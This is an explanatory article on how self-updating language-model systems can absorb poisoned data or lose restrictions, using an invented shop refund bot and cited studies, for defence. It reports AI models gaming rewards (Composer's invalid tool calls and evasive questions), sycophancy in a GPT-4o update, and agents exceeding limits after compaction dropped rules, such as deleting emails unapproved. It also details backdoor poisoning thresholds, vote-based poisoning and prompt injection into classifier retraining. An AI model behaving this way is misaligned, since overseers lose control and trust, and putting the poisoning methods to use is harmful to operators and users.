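# How Automatic Retraining and Prompt Repair Can Absorb Poisoned Data or Remove Restrictions, and How to Prevent It

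## How deployed language-model systems update themselves

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. Companies usually deploy one with standing instructions, stored notes, filters on its inputs and outputs, and software tools it can call, for instance to look up an order or send a payment. A model that acts through such tools is called an agent. Engineers used to change all these parts by hand between releases, but many systems now change some of them automatically, using evidence from their own recent work.

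An update loop is the repeated cycle in which a deployed system collects data, scores it, proposes a change to itself, tests the change and puts it into use. A self-healing system detects its own failures and changes itself to correct them, with little or no human work. Cursor retrains the model in its coding tool on how users respond to the code it writes, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can ship as often as every five hours. (Daily Dose of DS dates that account to March 2026.) Decagon, which sells customer-support agents, reports in *The new human agent working model* that its automated builder now makes more than half of all edits to its deployed agents' procedures and tools.

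An update meant to improve service can also weaken a restriction. A restriction is anything that limits what the system will do, such as a refusal the model learned in training, a line in its instructions, a filter, or a permission defined in code.

### One turn of the loop

In this invented example, an online shop's support assistant answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. It must never issue a refund above 100 dollars without a person's approval. The shop puts this rule in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user message. One turn of the shop's update loop has six steps.

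1. Collect. The software stores conversations, tool calls, star ratings and corrections. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, a guide to engineering practice, recommends flagging low-confidence outputs, unusual inputs and user corrections automatically, then checking for duplicates and inconsistent labels before any of it reaches training.
2. Score. A grader, which is a rule or model that scores an output and so steers or gates an update, marks each conversation. The shop's grader awards a point when the customer leaves satisfied and no employee had to step in.
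3. Propose. The loop produces a candidate, a proposed new version of the model, prompt, classifier or memory that is not yet in use. Here a prompt optimiser does the work: a program, usually itself a language model, that rewrites a prompt to raise a score. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* publishes a loop of this kind.
4. Gate. The gate is the test or approval a candidate must pass before it replaces the version in use. Decagon's loop runs each candidate on the conversation that exposed the problem and on several hundred others, and then a person must approve it, as Jiang (2026), in *Introducing Duet Autopilot*, describes. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) leaves the choice to the developer, who may review each change or connect the loop to a workflow that merges and deploys changes by itself.
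5. Put into use. Customers now talk to the new version.
6. Monitor. Staff or software watch satisfaction, complaints and costs. If these get worse, the shop can perform a rollback, returning the system to an earlier version. It may also keep a fixed baseline, an approved version that nobody alters and against which it compares every later candidate. Without one, each candidate faces only its immediate predecessor, and a long run of small losses can pass.

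The shop's records from the sixth step are the input to the first step of the next cycle, so a bad update also affects the evidence used for the update after it.

### What a loop can change

Researchers divide the changeable parts of a system in slightly different ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists model, context, tools and architecture, while *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists model, memory, tools and workflow. A five-part division is more useful for tracking restrictions, because operators put many of their rules in the system prompt and in safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block harmful inputs or outputs.

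| Part | Where a restriction can sit | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A trained refusal | Until someone restores an earlier copy or further training alters it |
| Safety classifiers | The boundary between what passes and what the classifier blocks | Until the next retraining, prompt edit or threshold change |
| System prompt | A sentence, such as the refund rule | Through every conversation until the next edit |
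| Stored memory | A saved rule, or a note limiting how far an earlier permission extends | Across sessions, until someone deletes or overwrites the entry |
| Tools and workflows | An approval step, or a permission check inside a tool | Through every later task that uses the tool or workflow |

Changes to a model's weights are the hardest updates to undo. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call them irreversible because nobody can precisely remove one lesson from a trained model, whereas an editor can restore a deleted sentence. "Irreversible" is a slight overstatement, since an operator who kept the old weights can load them again, but the operator then loses everything useful the model has learned since.

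People have also begun to automate the upkeep of classifiers. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes an optimising agent that repeatedly rewrites the prompts of safety filters but cannot modify the evaluation code. For workflows, Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a scheduled agent that compares earlier suggestions with people's responses and proposes a small edit to a file of working instructions. Once a reviewer merges the edit, the agent uses it in its next run.

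When a system condenses its memory, it can keep a claim but drop the limits its source placed on using it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. At the shop, "the manager approved 300 dollars for this customer, this once" could become "300-dollar refunds are approved".

### Absorption and removal

A loop can lose a restriction in two ways. One is absorption, in which the loop learns from poisoned data, meaning training examples, ratings or stored notes that someone planted to change the system's later behaviour. For example, a group of fraudsters might open hundreds of chats with the shop, use the same odd phrase in each, obtain a small refund and leave a five-star rating. The share of the training set made up of these chats is the poisoning rate. If retraining teaches the model to pay any sum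 when the phrase appears and to behave normally otherwise, the model has acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature.

A malicious message sent to a system that never changes usually does its damage within one session. Lin and colleagues point out that a self-updating system can write the message into its memory, its weights or a new tool, where it keeps working after the attacker has left. In their case study of Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-modification, all 40 attack payloads persisted and the built-in scanner blocked only one. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks. The agent then followed those rules on clean tasks.

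In removal, the loop drops a restriction with no attacker involved, and all the conversations and ratings may be honest. Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds nobody requested. They also measured a loss of this kind in a coding agent that spent three rounds distilling strategies from ordinary software tasks. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a system carries out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A filter for malicious data would probably not have flagged any of the training tasks.

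The cleanest measurements of how automatic processes remove restrictions come from compaction, which is simpler than retraining. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule early in a session, let the software summarise the session, and then requested something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while its full text was visible. After one summary, models broke it in 30% of runs, and in 43% of runs when the rule was a 100-dollar spending limit. Chen then had judges check 81 of the summaries for the rule. The rule had survived in 18 of them, and none of those runs ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the other 63.

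Chen made the summaries deliberately short, which raises these rates, and compaction changes only one session, whereas an update changes the product. But the same mechanism applies to updates, because a process selected for keeping the task going is not selected for keeping rules that the task does not need. Chen also found that violations rose far more for company-specific rules (50 points) than for prohibitions the models had learned in training (6 points). A refund limit is company-specific, since training does not teach a model that refunding 140 dollars is wrong. Rules in a protected system prompt survived compaction intact, but that protection would do little for the shop, where the prompt optimiser rewrites the system prompt itself.

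### Why neither failure raises an alarm

Suppose the shop tests candidates on 1,000 past conversations, 20 of which involve a refund above 100 dollars. The current version correctly hands those 20 to staff, but the grader gives each of them zero. It earns 800 points on the rest. A candidate that lacks the refund rule pays all 20 customers itself and scores 820, so it passes the gate as an improvement. Once it is live, the payments go through, the customers are pleased and no program reports an error. People discover that the rule is missing only when someone requests a refund it should have stopped and checks what happens.

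Commercial loops put pressure on restrictions that require handing a conversation to a human. Jiang (2026), in *Autopilot in production*, says that Decagon's customers can steer the loop by deflection rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human employee, and lists "guardrail calibration" among the areas the loop examines for gains. Decagon also lets customers put procedures off limits, and its test set is supposed to catch a sensitive complaint that no longer reaches a person. Neither of Jiang's accounts mentions a lost restriction, but both come from the vendor, and the deflection rate rises whether the loop removes needless handovers or necessary ones.

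Cursor found that its model had learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Its engineers had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model escaped the penalty for failing. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than with a benchmark, because people trying to get work done will object, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This argument is persuasive for faults users dislike. But a customer who has just received 140 dollars has no reason to complain, and users may even reward a fault, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

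A backdoor stays hidden unless the test set happens to contain the attacker's phrase, because without that phrase the poisoned version behaves like a good one.

Small trials can also mislead. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a toy inbox. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced, she explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) staged a similar task 100 times with another model. That model never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those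 30, the summary had dropped the instruction, and the model carried on with the task without it.

### Limits outside the loop's reach

Lin and colleagues write one turn of a loop as

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where θₜ is everything the loop can change at turn t, τₜ is the record of what the system did, rₜ is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns these into the next version. A restriction stored inside θ may be different after any turn. A restriction outside θ stays as it was, however corrupt the record or misguided the feedback.

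The shop could therefore put its limit in the payment service. Before sending more than 100 dollars, ordinary code checks for an approval that only staff can enter. A bad update may delete the limit from the prompt, and the model may then request 140 dollars, but the service rejects the request without that approval. It also logs the failure, so staff can see a problem that might otherwise go unnoticed. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial version that places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Under one example policy, the checkpoint always denies refunds above 500 dollars, regardless of the model's instructions. This guarantee covers only calls that pass through the checkpoint.

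Tests on customer-service tasks suggest that a check in code enforces a rule more reliably than a sentence in the prompt. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), an insistent customer got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to send a refund to the wrong account although the system prompt forbade it. With a check in code before the refund tool, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into such checks and cut violations on airline tasks about 25-fold with one model and 12-fold with another. The agent also made only a third as many changes to records on those tasks, though some of the missing changes were ones the policy forbade. On retail tasks it made as many changes as before, with no loss in tasks completed safely.

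None of these agents was updating itself, but a check in code should also survive a bad update as long as the update loop cannot write to where that code is stored. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this condition with a formal argument that a program able to rewrite any part of itself can rewrite its safety rules and the evaluator that protects them, so only a boundary outside the program preserves a rule unconditionally. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* accordingly advises that a self-improving system should never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) applies this in a research agent by rejecting any self-edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. Protecting a check does not make it correct, however, and two of the agent's graders were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

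The shop's limit has this kind of gap, because a check on each payment would let through three 60-dollar refunds for the same order. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total within a session, but these help only until the customer starts a new session, so the payment service would have to keep the total for each order. Some other rules can't be reduced to comparing numbers. "Pass a distressed customer to a person" requires judging language, so most of that restriction has to be in the prompt, the weights or a classifier, where an update can change it.

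## Choosing the data and feedback that may enter retraining

Rules that ordinary code can't enforce, such as passing a distressed customer to a person, depend on what the model has learned, which retraining changes. An operator can first protect these rules when the retraining loop selects which conversations and ratings to train on. Loops usually keep only a small part of what they collect, and this selection can give a few sources influence far out of proportion to their number.

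### From a click to a training example

A retraining loop needs a score for each interaction it trains on. Users sometimes give one directly, with a star rating or a thumbs-up, and software can also infer one from what people do. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with a code editor that suggests the next lines of a program. If the programmer presses Tab, the editor reports the suggestion as accepted. If ten seconds pass or the programmer types something else, the editor reports a rejection. This takes no effort from the programmer, but a good suggestion that takes twelve seconds to read counts as a rejection in training.

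Some retraining loops keep only the best-scored conversations and fine-tune the model to imitate its own replies in them. Others use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scored replies more likely and low-scored replies less likely. An attacker can exploit five-star ratings under either method. Under reinforcement learning, an attacker can also give one-star ratings to correct refusals to make them less likely.

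Suppose the shop collects 20,000 rated conversations a month and fine-tunes on the 2,000 with the best ratings. An attacker with 50 accounts submits four poisoned conversations from each and gives them all top marks. These 200 conversations are only 1% of the intake, but all of them are selected, so they make up 10% of the kept set. In general, if poisoned conversations always get top ratings, keeping a fraction *k* of the intake multiplies the poisoning rate by 1/*k*. A stricter quality filter therefore makes the problem worse. If the shop kept only the 1,000 top-rated conversations, one in five would be poisoned.

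A cap of one conversation per account leaves the attacker with 50 conversations, or 2.5% of the kept set if honest conversations fill the 150 free places. The shop can't easily judge its safety from that percentage, because experiments have mostly found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. By this measure, large language models look fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of their training text is more than most attackers could write.

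Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then gibberish, so a model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, but 100 never were. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, the 2025 International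 AI Safety Report highlights this result as undermining the intuition that more data dilutes poison.

Update loops rarely train a model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same work are closer to the shop's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger phrase. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without poison, so a gate built on such tests would have passed them.

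In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, for reasons they could not determine. This could help an operator somewhat if the attacker stops contributing, but an attacker with working accounts has no reason to stop.

Later experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters, though their results differ on how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden tool call in an agent and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs.

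| Experiment | Behaviour planted | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | Below about 50 examples | Above about 50 examples |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | A hidden tool call | Below 750 examples | Usually from about 1,000 examples |

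Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. *SilentCall* counts a backdoor as installed only when it works at least 90% of the time. The attack in *The 'Sure' Trap* levelled off at around 80%, so it would have failed that test however many poisoned examples it used. The behaviours also differ. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the trigger in *The 'Sure' Trap* produced only the word "Sure", with nothing harmful after it. Each threshold therefore applies only to one behaviour and one way of training, and the shop can't treat any of them as a safe limit for its own retraining loop.

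A small kept set may even protect the shop against the harder kind of backdoor. In *SilentCall*, 750 poisoned examples failed even when they made up 49% of the training set. Clean examples also kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger, so an attacker whose poison outnumbered them would produce a model that misbehaves openly. An attacker who needed 1,000 examples would have to fill half of the shop's 2,000 places, which leaves almost no margin between using too few to work and so many that the model misbehaves openly. The 200 examples in the invented attack would fall well short of that number. But they are four times the threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap*, and the cap of one per account brings them down to about that threshold.

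Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples to acquire a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) ran the same attack on two models from one family, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both needed dozens at most.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was far smaller than frontier models. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the safety training that normally follows. The possibility that safety training would remove the backdoor is less reassuring for an update loop, because retraining on production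 data may be the last step before customers use the model.

Because the number of poisoned conversations matters, the operator also has to track how it grows over time. If the shop's cap resets every month and the loop keeps training on old data, 50 accounts will contribute 200 poisoned conversations in four months. The cap should therefore cover the whole life of an account.

### What users can plant with votes

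In the experiments above, the attacker wrote the training examples. A customer normally provides only a prompt and a rating, and the model writes the reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that these inputs are enough to plant content.

The attacker wants to teach the model that an invented animal called a wag exists. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists, then votes for the false sentence whenever it appears. The coin flip is needed because the attacker would have nothing to vote for if the model never produced the false sentence, and the vote would have no effect if the model always did. The prompt also works on stronger models. GPT-5 produced the false sentence 43% of the time, although the researchers did not retrain it.

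Researchers retrained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. The model chose the false claim about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 65% afterwards, if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each coin-flip prompt. Diluting the poisoned data gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples of a false financial headline among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the falsehood 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning.

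Free-form answers were much harder to corrupt. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model answered from what it already knew, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The result also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect as comparable under DPO, a common alternative to their main method, but they report a multiple-choice figure of 11% for it.

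The model's code was easier to corrupt. After 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its free-form programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its knowledge. If they are right, the shop has reason to worry, because its assistant already issues refunds every day and an attacker only needs it to issue more.

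The same experiments suggest that text written by users deserves more suspicion than their ratings. When the researchers added the false statements directly to the training set as replies, the model repeated them in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of free-form ones. A customer has nearly the same power if the loop trains on "corrected" answers they submit. The shop might cap the ratings it accepts and have staff check every correction.

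Hillel and colleagues worked with small open models, and commercial providers may have defences that outsiders can't examine. But attackers do submit false feedback on a large scale when they stand to gain from it. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's work against abuse, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. Negative ratings are just as easy to organise. In 2017 users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the rating of CNN's app, and a similar campaign could train an assistant to treat its correct refusals as mistakes.

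Poisoning can also be gradual enough that no single batch looks unusual. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learned what was normal from recent network traffic. After three weeks of adding junk traffic and increasing the volume by 5% a week, an attacker had a 50% chance of launching an attack unnoticed, compared with 4% when the detector learned from clean data. Each week's traffic looked normal because the previous week's had shifted what the detector treated as normal. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) developed a defence for the same detector, and *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that some neural detectors resist poisoning well even though they train continuously. A shop that compares each month's data only with the previous month's has the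 same weakness as the original detector. It should also compare new data with a fixed sample chosen at the start.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Honest ratings can also do damage. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty is usually called sycophancy.

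The update used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. In April OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

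A example with invented numbers shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. With 40% of the weight on thumbs ratings, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.66. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.680 to 0.665. Training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer, so a small change in the weighting can reverse what it learns. OpenAI gave no figures for its own weighting, and it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem and how much the other changes did.

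The candidate then passed nearly every check, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts before any customer sees it, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. But it was a poor independent check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to increase.

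Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". An automatic gate would almost certainly have approved the update too, since it did well on every metric the gate could have read.

The rollout finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

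OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers use a new version first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help where people come to regret what they first enjoyed, as with bad advice. It would do less for the shop, because a customer who wrongly received 140 dollars will be just as pleased a month later.

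### Training continuously on live behaviour

Cursor's coding model, Composer, shows both what training on live signals can achieve and how a model can exploit those signals. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version every five hours. For each version, they collect billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current one, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust the weights and run a set of tests before release. In an A/B test, the method made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor had already trained its autocomplete model on live reactions. That model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

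Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking the user to clarify a request instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so any single session would have looked fine, but over many sessions the model was editing less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

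A data filter that looked like sensible cleaning let Composer's other exploit, the invalid tool calls, go unpunished. The shop would create the same loophole if it discarded every conversation in which the assistant broke the refund rule. When it uses reinforcement learning, it should keep those conversations and score them as failures.

### Controls at intake and what they cost

Caps and later investigations depend on a record of where each example came from. The shop should store the account, the date, the rating and the model version that wrote the reply. If the loop rewrites a conversation or generates new examples from it, those copies need the same record. Otherwise, one poisoned chat can become ten examples that staff can't trace to an account. Storing the records costs little, but it keeps customers' identities attached to their conversations for longer, and when a customer asks the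 shop to delete their data, staff have to find it in the training sets too. The records let staff find an attacker's other contributions and make cleanup much easier, but they don't stop poisoning by themselves.

To limit what any one source can contribute, Bursztein recommends either a maximum number of examples per user or weights that fall as a user contributes more, and applies the same idea to internet addresses. If an account's second conversation counts for half, its third for a third and its fourth for a quarter, the attacker's 200 conversations count as about 104. A strict limit of one per account reduces them to 50. Either method also reduces the influence of honest customers who use the assistant a lot, and they may be the ones who run into its rarer faults.

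Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. Bursztein describes an active black market in accounts and internet addresses, which the industry's rate limits helped to create. The shop can make each account more expensive by accepting ratings only from customers with a paid order, and it can treat accounts that share a payment card as one source. An attacker can still buy 200 accounts and place 200 orders, but the refunds may no longer be worth the expense.

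A holding period is a delay before the loop may train on new data. Disputed payments, fraud reports and account closures often come days after the conversation. If the shop waits two weeks, it can drop conversations from accounts it has since closed and lower the score of a refund that turned out to be fraudulent. The delay does little against patient attackers whose accounts never come under suspicion.

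Holding data back causes few problems when a team fine-tunes once a month, but serious ones in a loop like Composer's. Jackson and colleagues want training data to come from the same version they are training, because data from older versions makes learning harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. At one release every five hours, two-week-old data would come from a model about 67 versions back. An operator who wants to release that often has to give up most of the delay and rely more on caps and on testing each candidate.

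Untrusted data should also be stored separately. Customers' conversations go into one store, and training may read only from another, which holds reviewed examples. The update loop should not have permission to write to the reviewed store, or it could approve its own data. The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing. At three minutes per conversation, reading all 2,000 kept examples takes 100 hours a month. Reading a random 100 takes five hours, and if 50 of the 2,000 are poisoned, the reviewers have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, though they may not recognise it as poisoned.

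Ratings and safety signals should stay separate, so that a high rating can't make up for a broken rule. If the shop combines them into one score, with three points off for a broken rule and four points for a delighted customer, a conversation that does both still gains a point, and retraining reinforces the violation. It is safer to check first whether each conversation followed the rules, using payment records and other evidence that customers can't edit, and then use ratings only to choose among the conversations that passed. Bursztein similarly advises that Google's systems should not turn abuse reports directly into penalties without other evidence. The same separation protects a safety classifier that retrains on user reports.

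This separation requires someone to write the safety checks and keep them accurate, and a check that is too strict will remove good conversations. Correct refusals may also miss the best-rated 2,000 even though they pass every check, because customers rarely give five stars when the assistant refuses a 140-dollar refund. The shop can reserve part of the kept set for these refusals, though this would lower the set's average rating somewhat.

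### Where screening falls short

In screening, a person, a rule or another model checks each example and rejects the bad ones. This catches crude attacks, such as a chat that orders the assistant to ignore its limits. It would probably miss the fraudsters' chats, since each one shows a satisfied customer receiving a refund that the policy allows. Their shared phrase stands out only across many chats, so the shop also needs to search for phrases that recur in unrelated accounts and nearly always accompany a refund. This search takes more computing than checking chats one by one, and it will sometimes flag a harmless advertising slogan that many customers repeat.

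A careful enough attacker can get past a monitor that reads individual examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not want. Checking a batch by training on it alone does not always help either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. The shop should therefore test a model trained on the full mixture it intends to use.

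Screening the text also misses harm that enters through the scores. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments in which a misaligned teacher model guided a student model's training on the student's own answers. Before each training step, another model discarded 15 to 20% of the answers as misaligned or incoherent. After three passes of training, a student based on Llama gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it, and students based on two other models showed equally small differences. The filter had removed the bad answers, but the teacher still steered how the student learned from the rest. An operator whose loop uses one model to score or teach another has to vet the scoring or teaching model as carefully as the conversations, and has to vet the scores that a prompt optimiser receives with the same care.

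## Retraining safety classifiers on newly found attacks

A safety classifier has to learn from attacks, so some of its training data comes from attackers. Most attackers hope to get past the classifier unnoticed. But if the operator retrains it on newly discovered attacks, an attacker may want to be discovered, because the attack then influences what the classifier learns.

### From one attack to a thousand training samples

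Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. New jailbreaks appear faster than engineers can collect large sets of examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to retrain a classifier from very few examples.

The operator first catches a successful jailbreak, typically by checking the model's answers afterwards with a method too slow to use during a conversation. A language model then writes many variants that keep the jailbreak's style but ask for different harmful things. Finally, the operator fine-tunes the classifier on these variants, labeled harmful, and on ordinary conversations, labeled harmless.

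Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, with 1,000 variants of each. After the classifier learned from a single example of each kind, the attack success rate was more than 240 times lower on similar attacks and more than 15 times lower on altered versions it had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was 12% when the researchers trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% with the variants. False alarms on ordinary conversations barely rose, although the test was somewhat favorable because the harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test conversations.

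These are 2024 results on older models, but companies now use the method. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break the company's classifiers. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

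OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar "rapid response loop" for a browser agent, which retrains the agent itself. Most of the attacks in the loop come from an automated attacker that OpenAI built, but the loop can also imitate attacks outsiders have used. Some research systems need even less human work. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) stores any jailbreak that its input filter missed and its output filter caught, then uses it to update its collection of known attacks without human intervention. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that learns from its failures on live traffic with "minimal human confirmation".

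Operators have reason to retrain classifiers quickly, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public. A known bypass can also lead an operator to suspend its product. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

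Rapid retraining helps less when a single answer can do serious harm. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the operator then has time to fix the classifier.

### How 18 submissions can poison a classifier

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers could do this. They fine-tuned LlamaGuard 4 12B, an open safety classifier from Meta, on 3,000 attack samples and 3,000 harmless conversations. They used Google's Gemini models to generate the attack samples from 900 known jailbreaks, 300 of each of three kinds.

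The attacker in this experiment could only submit jailbreaks and had no access to the harmless conversations or the labels. Each submission had to remain a genuine harmful request, or the operator would have rejected it. The tampered submissions met that condition but also contained a prompt injection, which is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The injection steered the model that writes the variants into producing text the attacker chose. The pipeline labelled this text as harmful, like everything from that step, and the classifier learned from it.

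At a 1% poisoning rate, 60 of the 6,000 training samples are poisoned. The attacker tampered with one kind of jailbreak, and the 300 jailbreaks of that kind produced 1,000 samples, or about 3.33 each. The attacker therefore needed 60 / 3.33 = 18 submissions. The actual poisoning rate was slightly below 1% because the injection did not work every time.

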